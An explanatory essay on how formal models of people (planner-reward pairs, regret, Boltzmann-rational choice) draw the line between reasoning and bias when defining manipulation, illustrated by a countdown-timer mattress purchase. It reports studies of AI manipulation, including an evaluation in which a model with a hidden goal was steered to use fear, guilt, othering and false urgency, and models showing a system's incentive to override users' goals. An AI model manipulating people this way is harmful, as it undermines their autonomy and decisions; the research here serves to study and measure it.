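# Where formal models of people draw the line between reasoning and exploitable bias

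## What a human model is and what "bypassing reason" means

A human model is a mathematical description of how a person turns information and goals into beliefs and choices. Economists use such models to work out what people want from what they buy, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to build systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Under many definitions, manipulation means bypassing a person's reason or exploiting a bias. Applying such a definition with mathematical precision, say to check whether a recommender system manipulates its users, requires a human model that counts some mental processes as reasoning and others as bias or noise, and models differ in where they draw that line.

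### The countdown timer

A shopper finds a mattress at £400, down from £500. A timer counts down from ten minutes, and a notice warns that the discounted stock is nearly gone. She had meant to look at two other shops first, but she buys the mattress with three minutes left.

A shopper who buys before a countdown timer runs out may have responded to a reason, namely that stock was running out and waiting was risky, which a sensible person would take into account. In that case, the shop informed her. But the timer may instead have hurried her into skipping a comparison that mattered to her, in which case the shop exploited her. We can't tell which happened from the purchase alone, because it looks the same in both cases.

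Whether the timer was honest does not by itself settle the matter, though many timers are deceptive. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) ran an automated crawler over about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 shopping sites, looking for interface designs that steer users into choices. They found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites and had the crawler revisit them every four hours for five days. They classified 157 of the timers as deceptive because they restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed open.

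British consumer law draws the line at a seller falsely stating that an offer is time-limited in order to elicit an immediate decision and deprive people of time for an informed choice. In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority announced a £4.8 million penalty for the retailer Wayfair in *CMA fines firms £6 million for misleading sales tactics* (2026). Wayfair had advertised one-day deals with countdown timers, although the prices of many of the products stayed the same or fell after the deadline. Because the test concerns the seller's statement and its purpose, the regulator can condemn a false timer without working out how any particular buyer decided.

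That prohibition does not cover true timers, so judging them again depends on what happens in the buyer's mind. Mathur and colleagues list "scarcity bias" as the bias that countdown timers exploit. They take the label from earlier psychological literature and apply it to all 393 timers, including those in which they detected no deception. But a real deadline is a good reason to act sooner, so some of the hurry that a true timer causes is reasonable. The crawl recorded only web pages, so it cannot show how much of buyers' hurry is bias.

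Robert Sugden, Mengjie Wang and Daniel Zizzo tested how people respond to time-limited offers, and the University of East Anglia summarised their results in *Study shows shoppers reject offers made under time pressure* (2019). Sugden concluded that firms gain from such offers mainly because they stop people from comparing prices, rather than because time pressure makes decisions less rational. This suggests a third account of the mattress purchase, in which the buyer may reason well but has fewer options to consider. Timers may also be less effective than they seem. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, Cait Lamberton reports that, across repeated studies, countdown clocks did not work online as they do offline. She and her co-author think that shoppers recognise the clock as a sales tactic and resent it. Haste should therefore not be the default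 explanation for a purchase, although average results cannot show what happened in the mind of one buyer who did click.

### Policy, reward function, planner and regret

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supply a compact vocabulary for stating the disagreement.

A *policy* describes what a person would do in every situation. The mattress buyer's policy includes her purchase under the ten-minute timer, and also what she would have done with an hour on the clock, or after a friend had told her that the sale runs every week. For this example, we only need to know that she compares first when there is no timer and buys at once when the timer is running.

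A *reward function* represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each combination of a situation and an action. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every number by the same positive constant doesn't change the person's preferences. The table gives two invented reward functions for the buyer. The timer is accurate, so she loses the discount if she compares while it runs.

| What the buyer does | Value if she mainly wants a low price | Value if she mainly wants the right mattress |
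|---|---|---|
| Buys at once | 50 | 50 |
| Compares first, no timer | 70 | 70 |
| Compares first, timer running | 20 | 60 |

A *planner* is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write that it "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". A fully rational planner picks the action with the highest value. A hasty planner might do the same but give triple weight to any loss threatened by a deadline.

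A planner and a reward function together form a *planner-reward pair*, which is one candidate explanation of a policy. The pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. Suppose the buyer mainly wants a low price and has the fully rational planner. Without the timer, she compares, because comparing is worth 70 points and buying is worth 50. With the timer, she buys, because comparing is worth only 20. Suppose instead that she mainly wants the right mattress and has the hasty planner. Without the timer, she again compares. The timer actually lowers the value of comparing from 70 to 60, but she counts the loss as 30 points instead of 10, values comparing at 40, and buys. Both pairs produce the same policy.

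They differ in *regret*, which is how much worse a person does, by a given reward function, than the best available policy would do:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

Here s is the situation the person starts from, the last term is the total reward she can expect from following her own policy π, and the term before it is the total she could expect from the best policy for the reward function R. Regret is zero when no policy could have done better by her standards, and positive otherwise. For the bargain hunter facing the timer, it is 50 − 50 = 0. For the buyer who wanted the right mattress, it is 60 − 50 = 10. The "reason" and "haste" accounts therefore give different regrets, but only because each includes a different assumption about what she wanted.

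Regret measures how well a person does, which can differ from how well she reasons. If the timer is false, the discount would still have been available after a comparison. The rational bargain hunter believes the timer and buys at once, for a payoff of 50 instead of the 70 she could have had by comparing first. Her regret is 20, twice that of the hasty buyer under the true timer, although her only mistake was to trust the shop. A modeller could reduce her regret to zero by limiting the "best available policy" to what she was in a position to know, but that is a choice about the model and doesn't follow from the facts of the purchase.

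Most AI systems that learn from behaviour do not leave the planner open in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that people choose whatever has the highest value for them, give or take some random error. Much work on recommender systems assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. Such a system would infer from the mattress purchase that the buyer cares a great deal about discounts, and might show her more timers. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of this loop with manipulative advertisements, where people buy a product after seeing the advertisement and the system naively concludes that they really like the product. Random error does not describe the hasty planner, because that planner errs in the same direction whenever a clock is running. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues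 note that psychologists have documented many such systematic departures from this assumption, including framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion.

### Three readings of "bypassing reason"

Philosophers have studied manipulation without these formal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives two grounds for thinking that manipulation bypasses reason. First, manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so it presumably works by means that do not engage a person's rational capacities. Second, influences that clearly bypass those capacities seem manipulative to most people. The entry's example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that works the way such messages are popularly believed to, though real ones probably don't. The meaning of "bypassing" is less clear, and the entry describes three readings, all of which have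 difficulties.

In one sense, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any rational deliberation. The standard examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning, each imagined at full strength. The entry also considers adding appeals to unconscious motives, along the lines of the philosopher Eric Cave's work.

In one sense, an influence bypasses reason when the person is not conscious of it, so it never enters her conscious reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a prominent version of this view. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Other philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions stay hidden.

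**Non-rational input.** The person still deliberates, but the influence adds something non-rational to the process. The entry cites Joseph Raz, who says manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Whether the true timer bypasses reason depends on which reading we use. On the no-deliberation reading it almost certainly does not, since the buyer weighed something, however badly. On the no-awareness reading, the answer depends on what has to stay hidden. The timer is in plain view, but Mathur and colleagues classify timers as partly covert because at least some users do not realise that the clock is heightening their sense of urgency. On the non-rational-input reading, we have to decide whether felt urgency is a fair response to a deadline or a non-rational influence on the buyer, which was the original question.

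### Which part of the model is reason?

A mathematical definition of manipulation can refer only to things that the model contains. The parts described so far are a policy, a reward function and a planner, and none of them is called "reason". Anyone who formalises "bypasses reason" therefore has to choose a component, or a property of one, to represent reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint about models built on preferences alone, which they think leave out how "reasons for acting" guide people.

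Armstrong and Mindermann define an "indifferent" planner, which yields the same policy whatever the reward function, and this is a fairly natural way to model the no-deliberation reading. A buyer whose planner turned indifferent under a running clock would buy the mattress even if she had no use for one, and it seems fair to call that behaviour without deliberation. A planner-reward pair cannot capture the no-awareness reading, because nothing in the pair represents what the person notices about the influence on her. A modeller would have to add another component, such as the buyer's beliefs about what the shop is doing.

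The non-rational-input reading causes the most trouble, as the hasty planner shows. That planner triples the loss of the discount, which looks like a bias. But some people hate to miss a bargain, and for them the loss may really be three times as bad. The modeller can then move the factor of three out of the planner and into the reward function. Comparing under the timer now has a value of 40, the planner is fully rational, and the buyer's regret falls from 10 to zero. She does exactly what she did before, and even the arithmetic in her head could be the same. But her dislike of missing out now counts as a preference instead of a bias, and this changes the verdict on the shop.

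Armstrong and Mindermann encounter the same ambiguity when they formalise manipulation. They imagine an AI system that can make a person pursue a new goal. One planner-reward pair models her as still rational but with different wants after the change, while another keeps her wants the same and has a planner that no longer responds to them. Both pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but only under the second has the system overridden what she wants. They propose that overriding occurs when the system puts the person in a situation where her policy leads to high regret, but calculating regret requires first choosing a reward function.

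A similar difficulty arises in philosophy. Some accounts say that manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons without bypassing her reasoning altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons these accounts mean, since philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, procedural, prudential and several other notions of reason. Anyone building a formal model has to settle on an answer, but may choose it only because it makes the mathematics easy.

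Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of the buyer's policy would not determine which component counts as reason. Other kinds of evidence might, including the buyer's own view of her purchase. So might normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what a person wants or what counts as rational that observation of behaviour cannot supply. If these do not determine it either, then whether the shop manipulated her depends on which human model the investigator happened to pick.

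## Definitions of AI manipulation that depend on a human model

### Bypassed deliberation and exploited biases

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for "language agents", meaning machine-learning systems that act only by producing text. An agent manipulates a person if she responds to its output in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of three reasons: the agent has bypassed her rational deliberation, she has adopted a faulty mental state, or she faces a penalty from the agent for not doing what it says. Each reason comes from a different philosophical account of manipulation. The definition accepts any one of them because no single account covers all the familiar cases. Treating manipulation as trickery, for instance, leaves out charm and peer pressure.

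The benefit condition doesn't require a theory of the person, because Kenton and colleagues measure benefit by the agent's training objective, which its developers can often inspect. They also don't require the agent to intend anything. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a language model can learn to manipulate by imitating its training text, in which case the objective alone won't reveal it.

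The three reasons do need a theory of the person. Suppose the mattress shop adds a chatbot trained to maximise sales, and it truthfully tells the buyer that the discount ends in ten minutes. She registers the message and buys, and the chatbot benefits. To decide whether the message bypassed her deliberation, or whether her sense of urgency was a faulty mental state, we need to know how much urgency a ten-minute deadline warrants for someone with her aims. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what counts as bypassing rational deliberation.

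Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition may be too broad. They cite the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby's example of graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which arguably bypass rational decision-making but which many people would hesitate to call manipulative. Stories that play on the emotions and jokes that briefly set up a false belief could also count as manipulation under the definition. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including the beneficial kind. That seems reasonable for monitoring, but the definition still needs a human model. The images bypass reason only on a model in which reason responds only to new information. If the model instead assumes that smokers underrate a danger they know about in the abstract, a vivid picture might help them to reason better.

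El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, come closer to stating their human model. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. An AI output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. They define rationality as drawing coherent inferences and choosing actions that serve one's goals given one's beliefs. Heuristics are decision shortcuts, and biases are the systematic errors that result from relying on them.

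El-Sayed and colleagues give the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains as an example of a heuristic. This would cover the hasty mattress buyer, unless the extra weight she puts on the lost discount is a preference, in which case the chatbot has not exploited anything. They acknowledge that this part of their definition is contested, citing Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that simple heuristics can beat lengthy analysis under uncertainty and agreeing with critics that rational thought uses relevant emotions. If heuristics are often good ways to decide, exploiting one need not lead anyone into error, so the clause about degraded decision-making is needed to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Applying that clause requires a standard for good decision-making.

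The words "or misrepresenting information" are much easier to apply, because a regulator can check a statement, such as a false countdown timer, without modelling the listener. But false statements are only part of the concern, since a chatbot can flatter a user without saying anything a fact-checker could catch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attention has shifted from the mass broadcasting of misleading content towards subtler forms of manipulation, such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation, and researchers have only a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works.

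El-Sayed and colleagues also note that the same argument can be rational persuasion for one listener and manipulation for another. In their view, giving sound reasons in technical language that the listener can't follow would be manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. So classifying an argument requires some idea of who its audience is. They concede that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, though important in theory, is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations mix the two. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about his body in the same session.

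### Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers used this framework to design experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

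Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. About a third then read cards that argued mainly for one side. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of shifting their opinion in a particular direction. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

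Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome, a distinction they take from El-Sayed and colleagues. As a proxy for process harm, they counted the responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means setting up an out-group and blaming it
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news or those around them
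- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They recorded changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. A belief counted as strengthened if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale she already favoured, and as flipped if she crossed the midpoint. The behavioural measures included signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, and giving up part of a bonus to back the chosen position. The table shows the odds of each outcome relative to the odds for participants who read the cards, so 1 means no difference. The figure for explicit steering comes first in each cell.

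| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model influenced people most in finance and least in health, where the non-explicit version strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. The cards were more persuasive in health than in the other two domains, which may explain part of the gap.

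Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the public policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in that domain, so a high count of cues evidently does not imply a large effect on people. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while othering and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more belief change. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests.

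In practice, an output counts as manipulative if a second language model, the judge, finds any of the eight cues in it. The researchers rely on a human model earlier, when they choose and define the cues. They consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and kept the cues that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. Under their definitions, an appeal to fear must stir up "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, so the judge needs some idea of how much fear the real danger deserves. False urgency covers pressuring someone "by emphasising a limited timeframe". The definition does not require the time limit to be false, so read literally it could include the chatbot that truthfully mentions the mattress deadline.

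On clear cases, the judge matched expert labels with an accuracy of 0.948. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against two human labellers fell to 0.573. The team also measured agreement on a small sample of the hard cases using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this to suggest that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, notion of manipulation. But 0.15 is very weak agreement, and a simpler reading is that people given the same written definitions still draw the line in different places. Neither reading is secure, because the sample was small and the hard set contained no obvious negatives.

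The outcome measures have a different limitation. Akbulut and colleagues say that an outcome is harmful only if the change goes against the person's interests, but their measures record any change in the direction the model was pushing. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. They could not ethically inflict real harm on participants, so they probably had to use a proxy for it.

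The investment task shows what a direct measure would require. The researchers asked participants to maximise profit over five years, which supplies a reward function. In the British and American versions, the safer fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more. If the riskier fund gains or loses exactly 25%, it has the higher expected return when more than 57.5% of years are good. The fund descriptions didn't give the probability of a good year, so nobody can tell whether a participant whom the model talked into the riskier fund made a worse choice, even by the researchers' own goal.

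### Armstrong and Mindermann's override model

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann base a formal definition on their idea that manipulation leads people into high regret. They use "overriding" for every way an AI system might take control of what a person pursues, from manipulative advertisements to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

The model adds a variable to every state of the world, which is either 0 or 1 and affects only the person's policy. She follows her ordinary policy if the variable is 0, and whatever policy best serves another reward function, R^a, if it is 1. The AI system acts once, at the start, either leaving the variable at 0 or setting it to 1 and choosing R^a. The variable never changes after that. The model does not describe how setting the variable to 1 changes her policy, so it does not distinguish a misleading advertisement from a brain operation if they produce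 the same behaviour.

A mattress buyer might mainly want the right mattress and reason perfectly well when left alone. With the deadline running, she compares mattresses before buying, which is worth 60 points to her. The chatbot can send a message that makes her buy at once, which is worth 50 points to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners and two reward functions that might explain such a person. One planner is rational throughout. The other is rational at 0 but indifferent at 1, where it produces the new behaviour whatever she wants. The original reward function stays the same in both conditions, while the "twisted" one switches to R^a when the system intervenes. That gives four combinations:

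| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the message | Her regret after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | Original | She still compares first, which is false | Ruled out |
| Rational throughout | Twisted | It changed what she wants, and she pursues it rationally | 0 |
| Indifferent after the message | Twisted | It disabled her reasoning, but her behaviour happens to suit her new wants | 0 |
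| Indifferent after the message | Original | It made her act against what she still wants | 10 |

Three pairs fit everything she does in either condition, but only the last matches the ordinary idea that the chatbot has overridden her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann express its regret as a property of the system's action:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M^{*}, a, \dot{R}) = \max_{b}\left[V_{\dot{R}}^{\dot{\pi}'|b} - V_{\dot{R}}^{\dot{\pi}'|a}\right]$$

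Here M* is the environment with the added variable, a is the action the system took, and b ranges over all the actions it could have taken. Each V is the person's expected total reward after the corresponding action, measured by her original reward function Ṙ, given her full policy π̇′, which covers both conditions. Leaving the buyer alone has zero regret because she already does as well as she can. Sending the message has a regret of 60 − 50 = 10.

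Under Definition 11, given a compatible planner-reward pair, the system's action overrides the person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret. The definition sets no threshold for "high", and the result depends on the pair chosen, because under a pair with the twisted reward function the chatbot's action would not have counted as an override.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that the model has "no natural zero or default", so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her. Suppose the buyer is already hasty and would buy at once without any message. The system could have set the variable to 1 with her own original reward function as the target, which would have made her pursue what she wants perfectly. She would then have earned 60 instead of 50, so leaving her alone has a regret of 10, the same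 as manipulating the careful buyer. Rewiring her brain to make her compare mattresses would have no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann blame this mainly on the absence of "mental integrity" and "self-determination" from their formalism. It seems a serious defect in a definition of manipulation, since most people would object to the rewiring and not to the inaction.

They also show that a system trying to serve someone may have an incentive to override her. Suppose the system assigns a 1% probability to the twisted reward function, under which the message really does change what the careful buyer wants. Leaving her alone is worth 60. Sending the message is worth 0.99 × 50 plus 1% of whatever she gains under the new goal, so it scores higher if that gain exceeds 1,050 points. That is a lot on the buyer's scale, but the system picks the new goal and can look for one that is very easy to satisfy.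 With a hasty buyer, the system has an incentive to interfere even without the 1%, because making her rational already scores better than letting her choose.

### Testing the outcome and testing the process

With a human model, an influence can be tested in two ways. An *outcome test* checks whether the influence raised the person's regret. This differs slightly from Definition 11, which depends on whether her regret is high, and it avoids condemning a system for leaving a hasty person alone. But it requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the influence.

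A *process test* classifies influence by how it worked. The test divides the planner into a reasoning component and everything else, then checks whether the reasoning component alone, given the same reward function and message, would have responded as the person did. If so, the influence worked through reason. Otherwise, something else made the difference. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor El-Sayed and colleagues state such a test. It is a reconstruction of what "bypassing" and "exploiting" would have to mean in a model made of planners and reward functions.

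The two tests can disagree, as some familiar cases show. For the shop, the baseline is the same sale with no clock on the page, and the reasoning component picks the action that looks best given the available information.

| Influence and person | Outcome test | Process test |
|---|---|---|
| True timer, rational buyer who wants a low price | Regret falls from 30 to 0 | Passes |
| True timer, hasty buyer who wants the right mattress | Regret rises from 0 to 10 | Fails |
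| False timer, rational buyer who wants a low price | Regret rises from 0 to 20 | Passes |
| Graphic images, smoker who wants a long life and quits | Regret falls | Fails, if reason responds only to new information |

In the first row, the clock helped the buyer, who would otherwise have gone off to compare without knowing about the deadline and lost a discount that mattered to her. In the third, her reasoning worked properly on a false premise. This may be why El-Sayed and colleagues list misrepresentation separately from the exploitation of biases, since a test of her reasoning alone would not count the shop as manipulating her. The smoker is the reverse case, and Kenton and colleagues hesitate over it. The third pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's model is similar. The system has disabled the person's reasoning, but her regret is zero because what she does happens to suit her.

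The process test can also miss an attempted manipulation. If the buyer is hasty but mainly wants a low price, she buys at once with or without the extra weight on losses. Her reasoning component would have done the same, so the test detects no manipulation, even if the shop designed the clock to exploit her haste. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this by asking what an output is likely to do to people in general, which requires a model of a population rather than of one buyer.

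The result of the outcome test depends on the baseline. Compared with a sale that has no deadline, the true timer leaves the buyer who wants a low price worse off, because without a deadline she could have taken her time comparing and ended with 70 points instead of 50. Both baselines seem defensible, since the deadline can be treated either as a fact that the clock shows or as part of what the shop did to her.

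Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem for recommender systems. Taking the user's initial state as the baseline would count every significant change as harmful, including what she learns from the news. Some researchers instead estimate her "natural shifts", meaning how she would have changed without the recommender, but they must then decide whether "without" means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's system or no platform at all. And if people would naturally have become more polarised, a system that kept them moderate would count as a departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this approach still depends on a value judgement, now hidden in the design of the measurement.

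### Separating beliefs, preferences and the AI system

Both tests assume that the modeller can separate a person's reward function from the rest of her, and the person from the system influencing her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that these boundaries are always clear. They raise this in discussing causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how a system's decisions affect the world and its own reward. In their example, a recommender picks posts, the posts change the user's state, and her state affects how much reward the system can get later. A system trained to maximise total reward over time therefore has an incentive to change the user into someone easier to please.

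The diagram has a single node for the user's state at each moment. This is enough to reveal an incentive to influence her, but to tell whether the influence is manipulation, we would have to split the node into beliefs, preferences and perhaps a reasoning process. Carroll and colleagues say they have so far set aside the difficulty of drawing boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system.

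Their example of manipulation shows why the split is hard. A recommender leads someone into a long series of videos, and she keeps watching because of the time she has already put in, not because she is interested. This is the sunk cost fallacy if her reward function contains only interest in the videos. But some people like to finish what they start, and a modeller could treat that as a preference. The mattress buyer's urgency raises the same problem, and it could also simply be a belief that the discount is about to end.

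The boundary between the person and the AI system is also becoming harder to draw. Suppose the buyer asks an assistant to compare mattresses and chooses from the three it lists. If the assistant is an outside influence, we can ask whether her reasoning component would have responded to the list in the same way. If it is a tool she reasons with, like a calculator, it is part of the planner, and a skewed list is a flaw in her own reasoning that no outside party seems to have exploited.

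Looking inside the AI system may not show whether it is manipulating people either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system might represent the world in categories unlike ours, so its planning would not look like planning to influence anyone's mind even when it has that effect. Translating reliably between its categories and human ones could be computationally infeasible, or impossible.

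## Where Boltzmann-rational choice puts the line

A process test needs a planner whose reasoning component is clearly identified. In *Boltzmann-rational choice*, that component is a person's sensitivity to expected utility. People tend to choose the better option, and a parameter called β sets the size of their random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment.

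### From random choice to perfect choice

The model gives the probability P(c) that a person picks option c:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c')])}$$

E[U(c)] is the utility she expects from c. The sum runs over every option open to her, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a choice between two options, a and b, the formula simplifies to

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \mathbb{E}[U(b)]\big)$$

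The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a over b, which is zero when the two are equally likely. The table shows how β affects the choice when one option is better by 1.

| β | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Each value of β is a different planner. In all of them, the response to expected utility counts as reasoning, and everything else is noise without direction. The model takes a person's beliefs as given, so it also counts a shopper's response to a false countdown timer as reasoning, and she can fall for the timer however high her β is.

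### Luce's rule and maximum entropy

The formula grew out of an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It says that adding or removing other options should not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options. If a diner picks fish twice as often as pasta, she should still do so after the kitchen adds a curry. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, describes the steps from Luce's axiom to the Boltzmann model. The axiom implies that people choose options with probability proportional to their desirability. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the Luce-Shepard rule, and applying that rule to sequences of actions gives the Boltzmann model.

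The exponential is less arbitrary than it looks. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out an argument that goes back to Luce. Suppose the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference in utility, d, through some function ψ(d). If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂. The ratios multiply, so

$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

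If better options must also be more likely to be chosen, only ψ(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β satisfies the axioms. But Pitis uses them to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, and the proof is not evidence that people choose this way.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula differently. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough. Suppose we know only that a person falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. To avoid assuming anything more, Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the highest entropy, which spreads her choices as widely as ε allows. The result is Boltzmann-rational choice, with one value of β for each ε. In a one-off choice, ε is her regret. With a utility difference of 1, a β of 1 corresponds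 to a regret of 0.269 and a β of 0.2 to a regret of 0.450.

In this derivation, errors have no direction because the modeller does not know their direction. A modeller who knew that patients lean towards reassuring wording could add this as a constraint, and the formula would gain a term for the wording.

### Why reward learning uses the formula

Researchers in *reward learning*, who build systems that infer what people want, can easily apply Bayes' rule to the formula to work back from choices to preferences. Suppose a system starts with equal probabilities that a patient values surgery above drugs by 1 and that she values drugs above surgery by 1. If she chooses surgery, the probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to 73.1% with β at 1, but only to 55.0% with β at 0.2. If the system assumed perfect choice, the probability would rise to 100%, so a single mistake by the patient could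 permanently rule out her true reward function.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and a person switching a robot off. The person could have let the robot carry on, so the robot should infer that carrying on was probably worse by her standards.

With two options, the formula is called the Bradley-Terry model, and it underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters pick the better of two chatbot answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their picks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on reward differences.

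### Errors that cannot favour anyone

In this model, only a low β can explain a person's bad decisions. With a utility difference of 1, cutting β from 1 to 0.2 raises her chance of choosing the worse option from 26.9% to 45.0%. Cutting β to zero raises it to 50%, the maximum. So a confusing web page can make a shopper's choice more random, but it can't make her favour a worse mattress that the shop most wants to sell.

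*Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on human investors, separates *bounded* behaviour, which shows up as random errors, from *biased* behaviour, which departs systematically from the best choice. β describes only the bounded kind, even when it varies. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the person's situation, so a shopper could choose more randomly on a page with a clock, but the 50% ceiling remains. Jeon and colleagues also allow negative values of β, which describe an "anti-rational" person who tends to pick the worst option. That person works against her own interests whether or not anyone stands to gain, so she is a poor model of someone being manipulated.

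The model therefore doesn't describe the hasty mattress buyer, because her errors always favour buying at once. Anyone who fits it to her behaviour with a positive β has to conclude that she prefers to buy at once, and so mistakes the effect of the shop's manipulation for her own taste.

### Three explanations of a choice for surgery

Suppose patients with identical preferences choose between surgery and drugs (all numbers here are invented). When the options are worded neutrally, 73.1% choose surgery, which fits a utility difference of 1 and a β of 1. The clinic then adds that "90% survive" the operation, and the share choosing surgery rises to 90%, which matches the survival rate only by coincidence. This raises the log-odds of choosing surgery from 1 to ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.197.

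The patients may now value surgery more, perhaps because they had feared that the operation was more dangerous, so that the utility difference has risen to 2.197 while β is still 1. Or their values may be the same and their choices clearer, with β up from 1 to 2.197, because a plain figure was easier to take in. Or the wording may have added a bias of 1.197 to the log-odds, pushing them towards surgery without changing what they value or how clearly they choose. In that last case, the clinic has manipulated them, at least by a process test. The Boltzmann formula has no term for such a bias, so a researcher who adopts it has ruled out manipulation before looking at any choices.

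Further choices can test the β explanation. Suppose the clinic asks patients to choose between surgery and radiotherapy, which they prefer by 1 unit of utility under neutral wording. The survival figure still appears only next to surgery. If the figure raised β, patients should choose radiotherapy more consistently, and only 10% will choose surgery. If it added 1.197 to surgery's utility or to its log-odds, surgery goes from 1 behind to 0.197 ahead, and 54.9% will choose it.

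| Explanation | Choose surgery over drugs | Regret | Choose surgery over radiotherapy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, for comparison | 73.1% | 0.27 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| Surgery's utility rose | 90% | 0.22 | 54.9% | 0.09 |
| β rose | 90% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| The wording added a bias | 90% | 0.10 | 54.9% | 0.55 |

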